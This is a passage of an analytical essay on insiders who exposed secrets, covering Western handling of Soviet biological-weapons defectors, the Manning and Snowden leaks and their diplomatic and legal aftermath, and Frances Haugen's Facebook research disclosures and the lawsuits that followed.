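The denials continued all summer. When Thatcher raised the matter on 8 June, Gorbachev told her that there were facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. On 27 and 30 July, a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write the foreign minister's reply. Their text, headed *Biological weapons*, includes the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer to let Americans visit any of the biological facilities named in Baker's memo. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell and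 added that lying is always unproductive. He must have known about the programme after May 1990, although Alibek believed that it had been kept secret from him.

### What the inspectors saw

The offer of visits was the first concrete result of the protest. Negotiators took months to agree on team sizes, vaccinations, recording and the boundaries of each site, and Kelly notes that the Soviet side used those months to clean up. In January 1991 a small British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes, chosen because Pasechnik had known them well.

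At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis entered a steel test chamber and asked for light. His hosts said the bulb had burned out. When a colleague passed him a pocket torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held it for several minutes, apparently because he thought the torch was a secret sampling device. The inside of the chamber door was badly dented, as it would be after explosions. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door into place because it did not fit.

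At Koltsovo, the site of Vector, technical staff admitted that they worked on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the guides said that the mills in sealed enclosures were for grinding salt. A stranger would have learned little from this, but the inspectors could recognise the deception because a former director had already told them what the rooms were for. Davis says the hosts knew that the inspectors had this information.

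The team left more suspicious than when it arrived. On 15 March 1991 Baker told Gorbachev that there was a colossal programme, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. It is still unclear why Gorbachev, who gave up so many other weapons, left this programme alone. Hoffman lists possible explanations: Gorbachev may not have known the full details, the military promised to shut the programme down and did not, other officials told him that the Americans still had a programme of their own, and by 1990 he was losing the power to confront anybody. Any of these would fit a government in which even the president depended on the programme's managers for information.

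### Yeltsin and the three-power inspections

Boris Yeltsin was more forthcoming at first. In early 1992 he told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the programme had continued, that Gorbachev's government had deceived him about it, and that he wanted the programme's chiefs sacked. In April he banned the work and publicly admitted that it had been offensive. Russian officials later named Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo in a declaration to the United Nations.

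Then another defector contradicted the new assurances with information about Pasechnik's old institute, where Biopreparat's managers had decided in 1989 to end all military work. In August 1992 Hurd and Lawrence Eagleburger, the latter for the American government, wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Urban, who obtained the letter, reports that it mentioned work on mass production of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics.

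Britain, the United States and Russia signed an agreement in September 1992. Russia promised access to any non-military biological site at any time, and the three governments planned to exchange information on their past programmes. Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into the Leningrad institute. When it met in November, the Russian investigators watched while the British and American observers asked the questions, then concluded that nothing untoward was going on.

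Visits to four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, including a return to Obolensk, were more productive. At three of them the teams found evidence of activity since 1975, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for machines to fill weapons. But the agreement gave Russia the same rights, and Russian inspectors asked to see two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer. The company feared for its commercial secrets, and the inspectors got in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the episode did lasting damage to the American drug industry's view of inspections.

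The negotiators then turned to military sites, but Russia insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone could visit its army laboratories, and the process had ended by 1996. The governments carried out none of the agreement's plans except the visits to civilian sites. Foreign inspectors never entered the military institutes, including the one in Sverdlovsk.

### What Alibek added

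Alibek was born Kanatjan Alibekov in Kazakhstan and trained as an army doctor. He spent seventeen years in Biopreparat, ran the Stepnogorsk plant, and from 1988 to 1992 was the network's first deputy chief. He could describe parts of the programme that Pasechnik mostly could not, such as production plants, stockpiles, tests on monkeys on an island in the Aral Sea and a five-year plan with nearly 300 projects. He claims that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of plague and smallpox, and that in 1988 he helped staff officers plan to arm intercontinental missiles with germs. Other specialists dispute some of this, particularly the missile plan.

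Alibek also knew how the concealment worked, because he had been in charge of preparing for foreign inspectors. By 1988, a year before Pasechnik left, Biopreparat had a manual that answered every question a visitor might ask about a room or a machine, and employees had to memorise the answers. A special task force had the equivalent of $400,000 to invent a civilian identity for the network. It drew up plans for an imaginary vaccine-era "biodefence" plant so that guides could explain why ordinary laboratories needed such extreme protection. The director of the institute that housed the task force warned that only a very gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters were for pesticides, but Alibek sent him back to work.

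Alibek brought Karpov, the deputy foreign minister who had retreated in January, the formal Soviet reply to the 1990 protest. Karpov told him that he knew "none of what's written here is true", and signed it. No inspector at Obolensk could have found this kind of proof that an official knew the reply was false. Alibek is the only source for this conversation, but Katayev's papers support the general picture of ministers and officials drafting denials together.

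Both defectors came from the civilian side. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that Biopreparat's staff, including its managers, lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top. The officers who ran the military side have said nothing about the programme except to deny that it existed or was offensive. What the army meant to do with the weapons, and against whom, is therefore still largely guesswork. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again say that the work was purely defensive.

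### Two and a half years of silence

London and Washington knew the outline of the programme by the end of 1989. Yeltsin admitted to it publicly in April 1992, but the public did not learn who had exposed it until later. The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, not in 1994 as some accounts say. Urban's interview with him appeared in *The Spectator* on the 23rd of that month, with a statement that the British press had never named him before. Most of what Alibek told American officials from 1992 onwards reached ordinary readers only with his book, in 1999.

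The Soviet government knew within days that Pasechnik had gone. The secrecy kept his defection from everyone else, including the other states that had signed the treaty. The treaty's review conference took place in September 1991, while the defection was still secret.

The American and British governments had serious reasons for pressing Moscow privately. A former senior official told Alibek that their leaders feared a public quarrel would endanger other arms agreements and weaken Gorbachev, and believed that private pressure would be enough to end the programme. Their other business with Moscow in 1990 included the reunification of Germany and deep cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and Gorbachev's likely replacements were more hardline. Davis adds that the two governments promised not to condemn Moscow publicly if it admitted the truth. The private approach also got foreigners into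 Biopreparat's laboratories eight months after the protest, which, as Kelly says, would have been inconceivable a few years earlier.

Alibek, who benefited from the West's silence about Pasechnik's information, makes the case against it. He and Handelman write that disclosure would have hurt the Soviet Union more than "a dozen Sverdlovsks". Instead, Biopreparat went on developing new weapons for two more years. Staff there heard that the West had agreed to say nothing in return for a full answer to its protest. The answer was false, but the West still said nothing. Private pressure also had to pass through the officials who ran the programme, because Gorbachev relied on them for facts and Shevardnadze relied on them for what to say. A public accusation would have reached Soviet journalists and legislators, who had begun asking their own questions about Sverdlovsk in 1990.

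Publicity would probably have had a limited effect. Yeltsin's admission was public, and Pasechnik's story became public in early 1993, yet the army laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. The defections were also not responsible for all the dismantling that did occur. The Politburo had been discussing destroying germ weapon stockpiles since 1986, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring in foreign inspectors.

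On balance, the two governments' silence was defensible in 1990, when nobody had yet tested whether Gorbachev would respond to a private approach. It is much harder to defend after January 1991, because by then the inspectors had been inside the facilities, their hosts had lied to them about dented doors and salt mills, and Gorbachev was suggesting that the alleged programme might be a fantasy. The governments had little left to gain from discretion except Gorbachev's survival in office, and he had lost power by the end of the year.

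## Leakers of state secrets and the reactions of other countries

A government that takes in a defector may have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet. Britain kept Vladimir Pasechnik's story from the public for more than three years after he defected. After a leak, no government controls when the story comes out, though officials can ask editors to hold details back. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, flew to Hong Kong on 20 May 2013 with copies of its secret files. The first newspaper article based on them appeared sixteen days later.

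Leakers also provide information in files rather than interviews. British officials could question Pasechnik for months and ask him what a particular room was for. Officials can't question a file in this way, but anyone can read it, and a plaintiff can put it before a court. Files are also so easy to copy that leakers can hand over far more than they have read. Chelsea Manning and Snowden each copied hundreds of thousands of documents. Much of the argument about them arises because those documents contained both evidence of possible wrongdoing and ordinary military and diplomatic secrets.

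### What Manning gave to WikiLeaks

Manning, then known as Bradley Manning, was a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq when she began sending files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. She sent more than 700,000 in all.

| Material | Published | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad | April 2010 | One video |
| Afghan war logs (field reports, 2004–2009) | July 2010 | About 75,000 of 91,000 reports |
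| Iraq war logs (field reports, 2004–2009) | October 2010 | 391,832 reports |
| State Department cables | Mostly November 2010 to September 2011 | 251,287 cables |
| Assessments of Guantánamo prisoners | April 2011 | More than 700 files |

WikiLeaks gave the Afghan logs in advance to the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel*, whose reporters checked them and left out names that could endanger people. WikiLeaks held back some 15,000 reports, but those it published still named Afghans who had dealt with American forces. After heavy criticism, it removed names from the Iraq logs before publishing them. It released the cables more slowly, mainly those that its media partners had edited, and only about 6,300 were out by April 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ecuador expels U.S. ambassador* (2011). But an encrypted copy of the whole archive was circulating online, and a book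 by two *Guardian* journalists had printed the password. That summer, after readers had connected the two, WikiLeaks published every cable unedited, and its media partners condemned the release.

Some of this material concerned events that outsiders already knew about. The helicopter crew in the video killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had learned of the deaths at the time and had asked the military for the footage without success. The leak showed the public how the men had died. Iraq Body Count, which had been tallying civilian deaths mainly from press reports, used the Iraq logs to add about 15,000 deaths to a count that already exceeded 100,000. Outsiders had therefore already found most of the deaths they could now document. The logs revealed deaths that no reporter had heard of and proved that the military had been keeping records of civilian casualties.

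### Ambassadors, Tunisia and the troops in Iraq

Three American ambassadors lost their posts, at least for a time, because of the cables. Gene Cretz left Libya in January 2011 after WikiLeaks released a cable about Muammar Gaddafi's health and his reliance on a Ukrainian nurse. Carlos Pascual resigned as ambassador to Mexico in March. In April, Ecuador expelled Heather Hodges the day after *El País* published a cable in which she accused a former police commander of corruption and suggested that President Rafael Correa had known. The United States expelled Ecuador's ambassador in return, Courthouse News reported.

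None of these relationships had been smooth before the leak. Correa had expelled two American diplomats in 2009, also in a dispute about the police. Pascual's cables described Mexico's army as "risk averse" in the drug war, which infuriated President Felipe Calderón. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ouster of U.S. ambassador to Mexico continues to reverberate* (2011) attributes Pascual's departure to the cables only "in part". Leaders elsewhere "largely shrugged", according to Time's *Out of Ecuador*. Nearly every government could find something embarrassing in the archive, so the cables seem to have done most harm where a president already had a quarrel with Washington and could use a new grievance.

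The largest effect claimed for the cables is that they helped start the Tunisian revolution. In late November 2010, the Tunisian website Nawaat published cables in which the American ambassador described the greed of President Ben Ali's family. On 17 December, a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after a confrontation with local officials, and by 14 January protests had driven Ben Ali out of the country. Amnesty International, in its annual report for 2011, gave WikiLeaks and the newspapers some of the credit.

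The timing fits the claim that the leaked cables started the Tunisian revolution, but Tunisians already knew that the ruling family was corrupt. Miners and unemployed people in the Gafsa region had revolted in 2008, before the leak. *Qadhafi's Left Arm*, in the London Review of Books, reports that in Libya, too, local people already knew most of the supposed revelations. Tunisians could learn from the cables that Washington privately agreed with them, which may have made Ben Ali look less secure, but this is a much smaller role than starting a revolution.

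In Iraq the leak came closer to affecting a negotiation. A 2008 agreement required all American troops to leave by the end of 2011. During 2011 the two governments discussed keeping several thousand there as trainers, but the United States insisted that they have immunity from Iraqi courts. In late August, WikiLeaks published a cable containing a letter from a United Nations investigator about a 2006 raid at Ishaqi, in which American soldiers had allegedly handcuffed and shot at least ten people, including small children. An American inquiry had cleared the soldiers. After the cable was published, Iraq's government promised a new investigation, and in October Iraqi leaders refused to grant immunity. The cable made immunity harder to defend in public. But the deadline had been set almost three years earlier, and powerful Iraqi factions had opposed any extension from the start, so the talks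 would probably have failed anyway.

### What Snowden's documents showed

Snowden worked with a few chosen journalists and let them decide what to publish. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. The next day the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, a programme for obtaining emails, chats, photographs and other material from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other internet companies. The companies denied early reports that the agency had direct access to their servers, and officials later explained that it obtained the data of specific foreign targets through legal demands.

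David Medine, chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, described the NSA's telephone programme to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). He said the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain companies, including numbers, times and durations but not what anyone said. An analyst began with a number that an official had found reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If each number had been in touch with 75 others, with no overlap, the three steps would take in more than 420,000 numbers.

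The NSA had been collecting these records since late 2001, at first on the president's authority alone. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, had approved the programme since May 2006, but none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining why it was legal until August 2013, almost three months after the *Guardian*'s article. Outsiders had little chance of discovering this, because a customer's phone works the same when the telephone company sends a copy of its records to the government. Former NSA officials had made similar allegations, but without Snowden's documents.

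### Protests and the United Nations

Among America's friends, Brazil and Germany reacted most strongly. President Dilma Rousseff postponed a state visit to Washington after Brazilian television reported in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on her communications. In October the German government learned that the agency had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel complained to President Barack Obama, whose office answered that the United States was not monitoring her and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so in the past.

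These quarrels would not have happened without the leak, since neither leader had known of the spying, but their practical effects were modest. Germany sought a mutual no-spying agreement with the United States and failed to get one. Its federal prosecutor opened an investigation into the monitoring of Merkel's phone but dropped it in 2015 for lack of evidence that would stand up in court. Germany was also in an awkward position to complain, because its own foreign intelligence service had been passing the NSA large amounts of intercepted data, as *Der Spiegel* reported from Snowden's files.

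The two countries took the matter to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on privacy in the digital age in December 2013. The resolution affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and asked the UN's human rights commissioner for a report, but it was not binding. Before it was adopted, the United States and its close intelligence partners had negotiated a softer text that did not describe surveillance abroad as a human rights violation. A UN expert on free expression had already criticised state surveillance in a report submitted before the first Snowden story, but the leak brought the issue powerful sponsors and led to the resolution.

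### The end of Safe Harbor

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission decided that American companies offered enough protection if they signed up to a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbor. More than 4,000 companies eventually relied on Safe Harbor.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had been filing complaints about Facebook with the Irish data regulator since 2011. In June 2013 he filed a new one, arguing that PRISM showed his data was not safe in the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already declared Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems took the regulator to the Irish High Court, which referred the question to the European Union's Court of Justice.

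On 6 October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that national regulators must examine such complaints, and declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid. It did not rule on what the NSA did. It found that the Commission had never properly established that American law protected Europeans' data, and that companies in the scheme had to put American security demands ahead of its privacy principles. The judges added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy.

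Safe Harbor had drawn criticism before Snowden. The Commission's reviews found weak compliance in the early 2000s, and in 2010 German regulators warned companies not to rely on a partner's membership without checking it. Those criticisms concerned how companies behaved. Snowden's documents made access by the American government the central issue, and it remained so when the same court annulled a replacement agreement in 2020. Of all the foreign reactions, this was the clearest case of a leaked document leading to a binding result.

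### The USA Freedom Act

Within a week of the first article, thirteen US senators asked the privacy board to investigate. The board was barely ready, as Medine, its only full-time member, had taken his oath on 29 May. In January 2014 it concluded that the telephone programme had no adequate basis in Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on. That section lets the FBI, not the NSA, obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The board found that the NSA's collection had no connection to any specific investigation, and that calling every record in the country relevant would make the word meaningless. It also objected that the section covers records a company already has, whereas the NSA required new ones every day. It found no evidence of bad faith by officials. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis and wrote separate statements.

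A federal appeals court also ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015. Earlier plaintiffs had been unable to prove that the NSA had collected their records, but the leaked order provided that proof in this case, which allowed it to go ahead. The following month Obama signed the USA Freedom Act, which stopped the NSA from collecting the records in bulk. The telephone companies kept them instead, and the government could request records connected to a specific number. The NSA gave up this reduced version of the programme in 2019.

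Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress would have had to vote on it even if there had been no leak. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned since 2011 that the government was interpreting the law in a way that would shock the public, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining how. Without the leak, Congress would most likely have renewed the section, as it had in 2011. But the Act did little for foreigners. PRISM rested on a different law, which Congress renewed in 2018 and 2024.

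### Why no treaty followed

James Lewis, an American security analyst, wrote in Newsday that calls for a treaty against spying were naive and compared the idea to a treaty banning sex. Craig Forcese, a Canadian law professor, explained in World Politics Review's *Global Insider* that states have never had much incentive to regulate peacetime spying by treaty. They all spy and all want to remain free to condemn others for it, and unclear law allows them to do both.

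Legal scholars disagree about how unclear international law on espionage is. Beim argues in *Enforcing a Prohibition on International Espionage* that most peacetime espionage is probably already illegal as intervention in another state's affairs, although the ban often goes unenforced and few countries have "clean hands". Lubin likewise rejects the orthodox view that international law does not address how states gather intelligence. A writer for Just Security, a website on law and security policy, doubted that human rights treaties covered the surveillance that Snowden had exposed. If Beim is right, the existing ban needs enforcement, which another treaty would not necessarily provide.

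A treaty would also be hard to police. Satellites and inspectors can count missiles under an arms treaty, but a state that broke a promise not to intercept a neighbour's calls would leave few signs, and the neighbour might well find out only through another leak like Snowden's. A government that kept its promise would be giving up intelligence with no assurance that others were doing the same.

Courts and legislatures could act because they did not need the agreement of the states doing the spying. Schrems needed only one complaint and a court willing to hear it. The judges could not give the NSA orders, but they could stop European companies from relying on Safe Harbor. Members of Congress had voters whose own calls were in the database. Foreigners had the most reason to want a treaty, but they could not vote in the country that was spying on them, and their own governments were often spying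 on other people.

### How much damage the leaks did

Days after WikiLeaks published the Afghan logs, Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior US military officer, said WikiLeaks might already have on its hands "the blood of some young soldier or that of an Afghan family". In an August 2010 letter, Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote that the review so far had found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised, though he did not dismiss the risk, WBUR (2010) reported. He later called some of the alarm over the leaks "fairly significantly overwrought".

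The fullest public test of whether Manning's leaks had caused deaths came at the sentencing in 2013. Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review, testified that his task force had found the names of more than 900 Afghans potentially at risk, according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names*. He knew of one killing that the Taliban had linked to the leaked logs, but the dead man's name was not in them, and the judge excluded the Taliban's claim as hearsay. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports that officials credited the lack of proven deaths to their efforts to limit the danger. The officials could not find everyone named, so an unnoticed killing remains possible.

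The Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013) reported that Carr also described less dramatic harm. He said that sources "quit talking to us" and that talks with other countries about taking Guantánamo prisoners stalled after those countries read the leaked assessments. But he did not name anyone the leaks had hurt.

The Pentagon's internal findings were similarly mixed. More than 20 agencies reviewed 740,000 pages line by line for a June 2011 report, which BuzzFeed News obtained through a lawsuit. The report found no "significant impact" on operations from the Afghan documents but potentially "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports* describes another assessment, in which a team that worked against roadside bombs predicted that more local people would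 be intimidated or assassinated. At Manning's trial, prosecutors quoted selectively from the June 2011 report, which Manning's lawyers were not allowed to read. More than half of the released text is blacked out. On the public evidence, the leak put people in danger, but nobody has shown that it killed any of them.

Snowden's case is harder to judge. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, spoke of "irreversible and significant damage", according to OPB's *A decade on, Edward Snowden remains in Russia* (2023). The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says that he removed more than 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence matters unrelated to anyone's privacy, and that the United States lost sources of intelligence that had saved American lives. But it also says that the full damage is unknown, because the intelligence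 agencies had assessed only a small subset of the documents, although the Pentagon had reviewed them all.

The public parts of the Pentagon's assessments mostly measure what was exposed. Information Review Task Force 2, the military team that assessed the Snowden documents, called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering" in a report that censors have almost entirely redacted. A later Pentagon review listed 13 high-risk issues. For eight of them, the danger to American troops depended on whether Russia or China had obtained the information, according to highlights published by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee also alleged that Snowden was in contact with Russian intelligence, which he denied.

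The evidence on the telephone programme is much better. The privacy board, which had access to classified briefings, found no case in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation", as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*. Obama's review group and a federal judge, Richard Leon, had reached much the same view, according to Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014). In 2020 another appeals court ruled that the programme had been illegal.

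Exposing that programme therefore probably did little harm to security, but the same conclusion does not extend to the rest of the archive. Snowden also told a Hong Kong newspaper that American agents had been hacking networks around the world for years, and his files led to stories about the bugging of European Union offices. Such stories exposed ordinary foreign espionage, and the government's claims of damage are most plausible for them, though outsiders can't check those claims.

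### What happened to Manning and Snowden

The Army arrested Manning in May 2010, after she confided in a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who alerted the authorities. In July 2013 a military judge acquitted her of the most serious charge, aiding the enemy. She received 35 years for six violations of the Espionage Act and 14 other offences, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May after seven years in custody. An Army appeals court still upheld the conviction and the original sentence in 2018, The Washington Times (2018) reported. From March 2019 she spent most of a year back in jail for refusing to testify to a grand jury about WikiLeaks. Its founder, Julian Assange, pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in 2024 and went free after five years in a British prison.

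Snowden has never stood trial. Prosecutors charged him in June 2013 with espionage and theft of government property. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, where he was stranded in the airport after the United States revoked his passport. Russia gave him asylum that August and citizenship in 2022. In a civil case over his memoir, he agreed to forfeit more than $5 million in earnings from the book and speeches, according to CNN's *Edward Snowden Fast Facts*. He was still living in Moscow in October 2026, when his wife and children were applying for Russian citizenship, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

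The House committee says that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because American law does not protect people who give classified information to the public. It found no sign that he had reported concerns about surveillance to any oversight official, and says he could have come to the committee. Snowden said that he had raised concerns with colleagues and managers, and that existing law would not have protected him. As a contractor, he did have weaker protection than a government employee. The committee did not interview him or his co-workers because it did not want to disrupt a possible prosecution.

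A lawful complaint to the House intelligence committee would also have reached people who already had access to information about the telephone programme. Senators Wyden and Udall, who sat on the Senate intelligence committee, had spent two years trying to warn the public without breaking the law.

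## Frances Haugen and Facebook's internal research

Facebook's internal research concerned the possibility that Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app, was making some of its teenage users miserable. This harm was less definite than the surveillance programmes described in Snowden's files, which either existed or did not. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 girls would develop an eating disorder without the app, and 25 with it. Neither the girls nor their doctors could tell which five would otherwise have stayed well. Detecting the difference requires comparing large numbers of users, ideally with a record of what each of them saw.

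Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had those records. The Conversation's *Facebook Knew for 1 1/2 years Instagram Is Bad for Teens* (2021) reports that outside researchers had been documenting harm to teenagers for years, but they mostly had to rely on what people remembered about their own use, and their results conflicted. The Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski, whose studies had found little connection between social media and depression, complained that "we can't study the active ingredient". Facebook's executives cited the Oxford studies in public instead of their own data.

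In August 2021 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that included none of its studies, according to Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. The company said it kept the studies confidential to encourage frank discussion among its staff. Blumenthal suspected that Facebook was hiding something, but he could not show what its managers had read.

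### How the documents came out

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on civic integrity, which covers problems such as election misinformation. The company's researchers posted their slides on an internal message board, so she could read studies unrelated to her job. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages on her screen.

She gave copies to the *Journal*, which began publishing its Facebook Files series on 13 September. She also made eight disclosures to the SEC, which included 19 internal studies on teenagers' health, according to the Shorenstein Center at Harvard. Because the SEC protects investors, her lawyers argued that Facebook had misled its shareholders. Going to the SEC gave her a legal footing she would not have had if she had gone only to a newspaper.

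Haugen revealed her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. In her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she argued that regulation had to begin with access to data for research that Facebook did not direct, because only Facebook "gets to look under the hood". Congress received redacted copies of her documents, and a larger group of news organisations obtained these copies and published their own stories in late October.

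### What the Instagram studies measured

The most famous finding, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", comes from a slide that researchers shared inside the company in November 2019. The survey behind it covered about 22,400 users in several countries, according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about difficult experiences in the past 30 days. Those who reported a problem could then get further questions, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or made no difference.

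The *Journal* also reported that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced the thoughts to Instagram. Those figures came from a 2019 study that combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with an online survey of about 2,500.

Two later studies were much larger. In the spring of 2020, about 100,000 people in nine countries answered questions about social comparison, and the researchers matched the answers with Facebook's data on what those people had seen, which no outsider could have done without access to that data. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed reported more negative comparison, while those who saw more celebrities in Stories, where posts disappear after a day, reported less. In February 2021 Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 48 per cent often or always compared their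 appearance with others' on Instagram, against 33 per cent of all users, and 37 per cent often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance.

### Were the small surveys misread?

Facebook's head of research replied within two weeks. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. Of those girls, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems on the slide, such as loneliness and anxiety, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook then released two of the studies with its own notes on every slide.

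Much of this criticism is correct. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image, according to Facebook's notes. They were not a random sample, and even with a random sample of that size, a result of one in three could easily be off by seven or eight percentage points in either direction. The suicide figures were weaker still, because only 16 respondents reported suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. Facebook also said that the percentages left out every teenager who had no problems or whose problems had all started elsewhere. The *Journal* did mention that the slide was about girls "who experience the issues", but a reader could easily miss it.

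Facebook was also right that none of these surveys could establish cause, because they recorded what people believed Instagram did to them. An unhappy teenager may blame an app for feelings that have another source. The psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2021), that the large published studies of young people's media use were "mostly null".

But the complaint about small samples does not apply to the surveys of 50,000 and 100,000 people. In 2020 Facebook also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, that came closer to testing cause. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court filings described by Carrier Management (2025), the company then called off further work instead of publishing the results. The study became public through a lawsuit by school districts. It concerned Facebook,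 not Instagram, and Meta says the plaintiffs have taken its documents out of context.

The leaked studies are therefore poor evidence of how many girls Instagram harms, but much better evidence of what Facebook's managers had heard from their own researchers. Wells and colleagues reported that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited the research. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that social apps could have mental health benefits, and in May the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the effect on teenagers was probably "quite small". Neither statement was necessarily false, but both left out the company's internal warning, which the public had not seen.

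The documents also recorded managers' motives. Facebook had tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts and found that this did not improve users' overall well-being. Executives recommended introducing the option anyway, partly because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. Mosseri did admit publicly that the change had made little difference to how people felt.

### Separate rules for prominent accounts

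The first article in the *Journal*'s series used internal documents to describe cross-check, or XCheck, a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users special treatment. Facebook had said that its rules applied equally to everybody. Under XCheck, some users could break the rules without penalty, while posts by others stayed online until an employee had reviewed them. The programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020.

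Outsiders had noticed that famous people went unpunished for posts that would have got other users banned. Each case could have been a moderator's mistake, and only an internal record could prove that it was policy. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, examined the cross-check programme after the leak. In December 2022 it concluded that the company had designed the programme more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights.

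### Lawsuits, verdicts and new laws

In May 2021, before the leak, 44 state attorneys general objected to Facebook's plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook suspended the project about two weeks after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls. A group of states then investigated the company, and dozens sued it in 2023, accusing it of designing addictive features and concealing the harm.

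The first verdict came in a separate case brought by New Mexico. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). That was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. On 25 March a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It awarded her $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

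The states' own trial began in Oakland, California, in August and ended within days, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle with 47 states. Meta also agreed to limit children's daily time on its apps, stop notifications during school hours and introduce stronger age checks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the states' accusations were true.

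Haugen's documents were only part of the evidence in these cases. In New Mexico, state investigators had posed as children online, and jurors heard from Meta executives and other former employees. Haugen did not testify, and the jury asked whether it would see what she had leaked. *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying* (Hughes, 2026) nevertheless describes the leak as a watershed that led to the trial. That seems fair, because the leak gave the states a reason to investigate and their lawyers learned from it what kind of study to demand. Courts could then compel Meta to produce far more than one employee could photograph. Given the states' earlier concerns, some of these lawsuits would probably have happened without the leak, but the states would have started with less information.

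The effect on legislation is harder to isolate. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, after their hearings on the documents. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, which is close to what Haugen had asked for, but the European Commission had proposed the law nine months before the leak.

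### Later insiders at Meta

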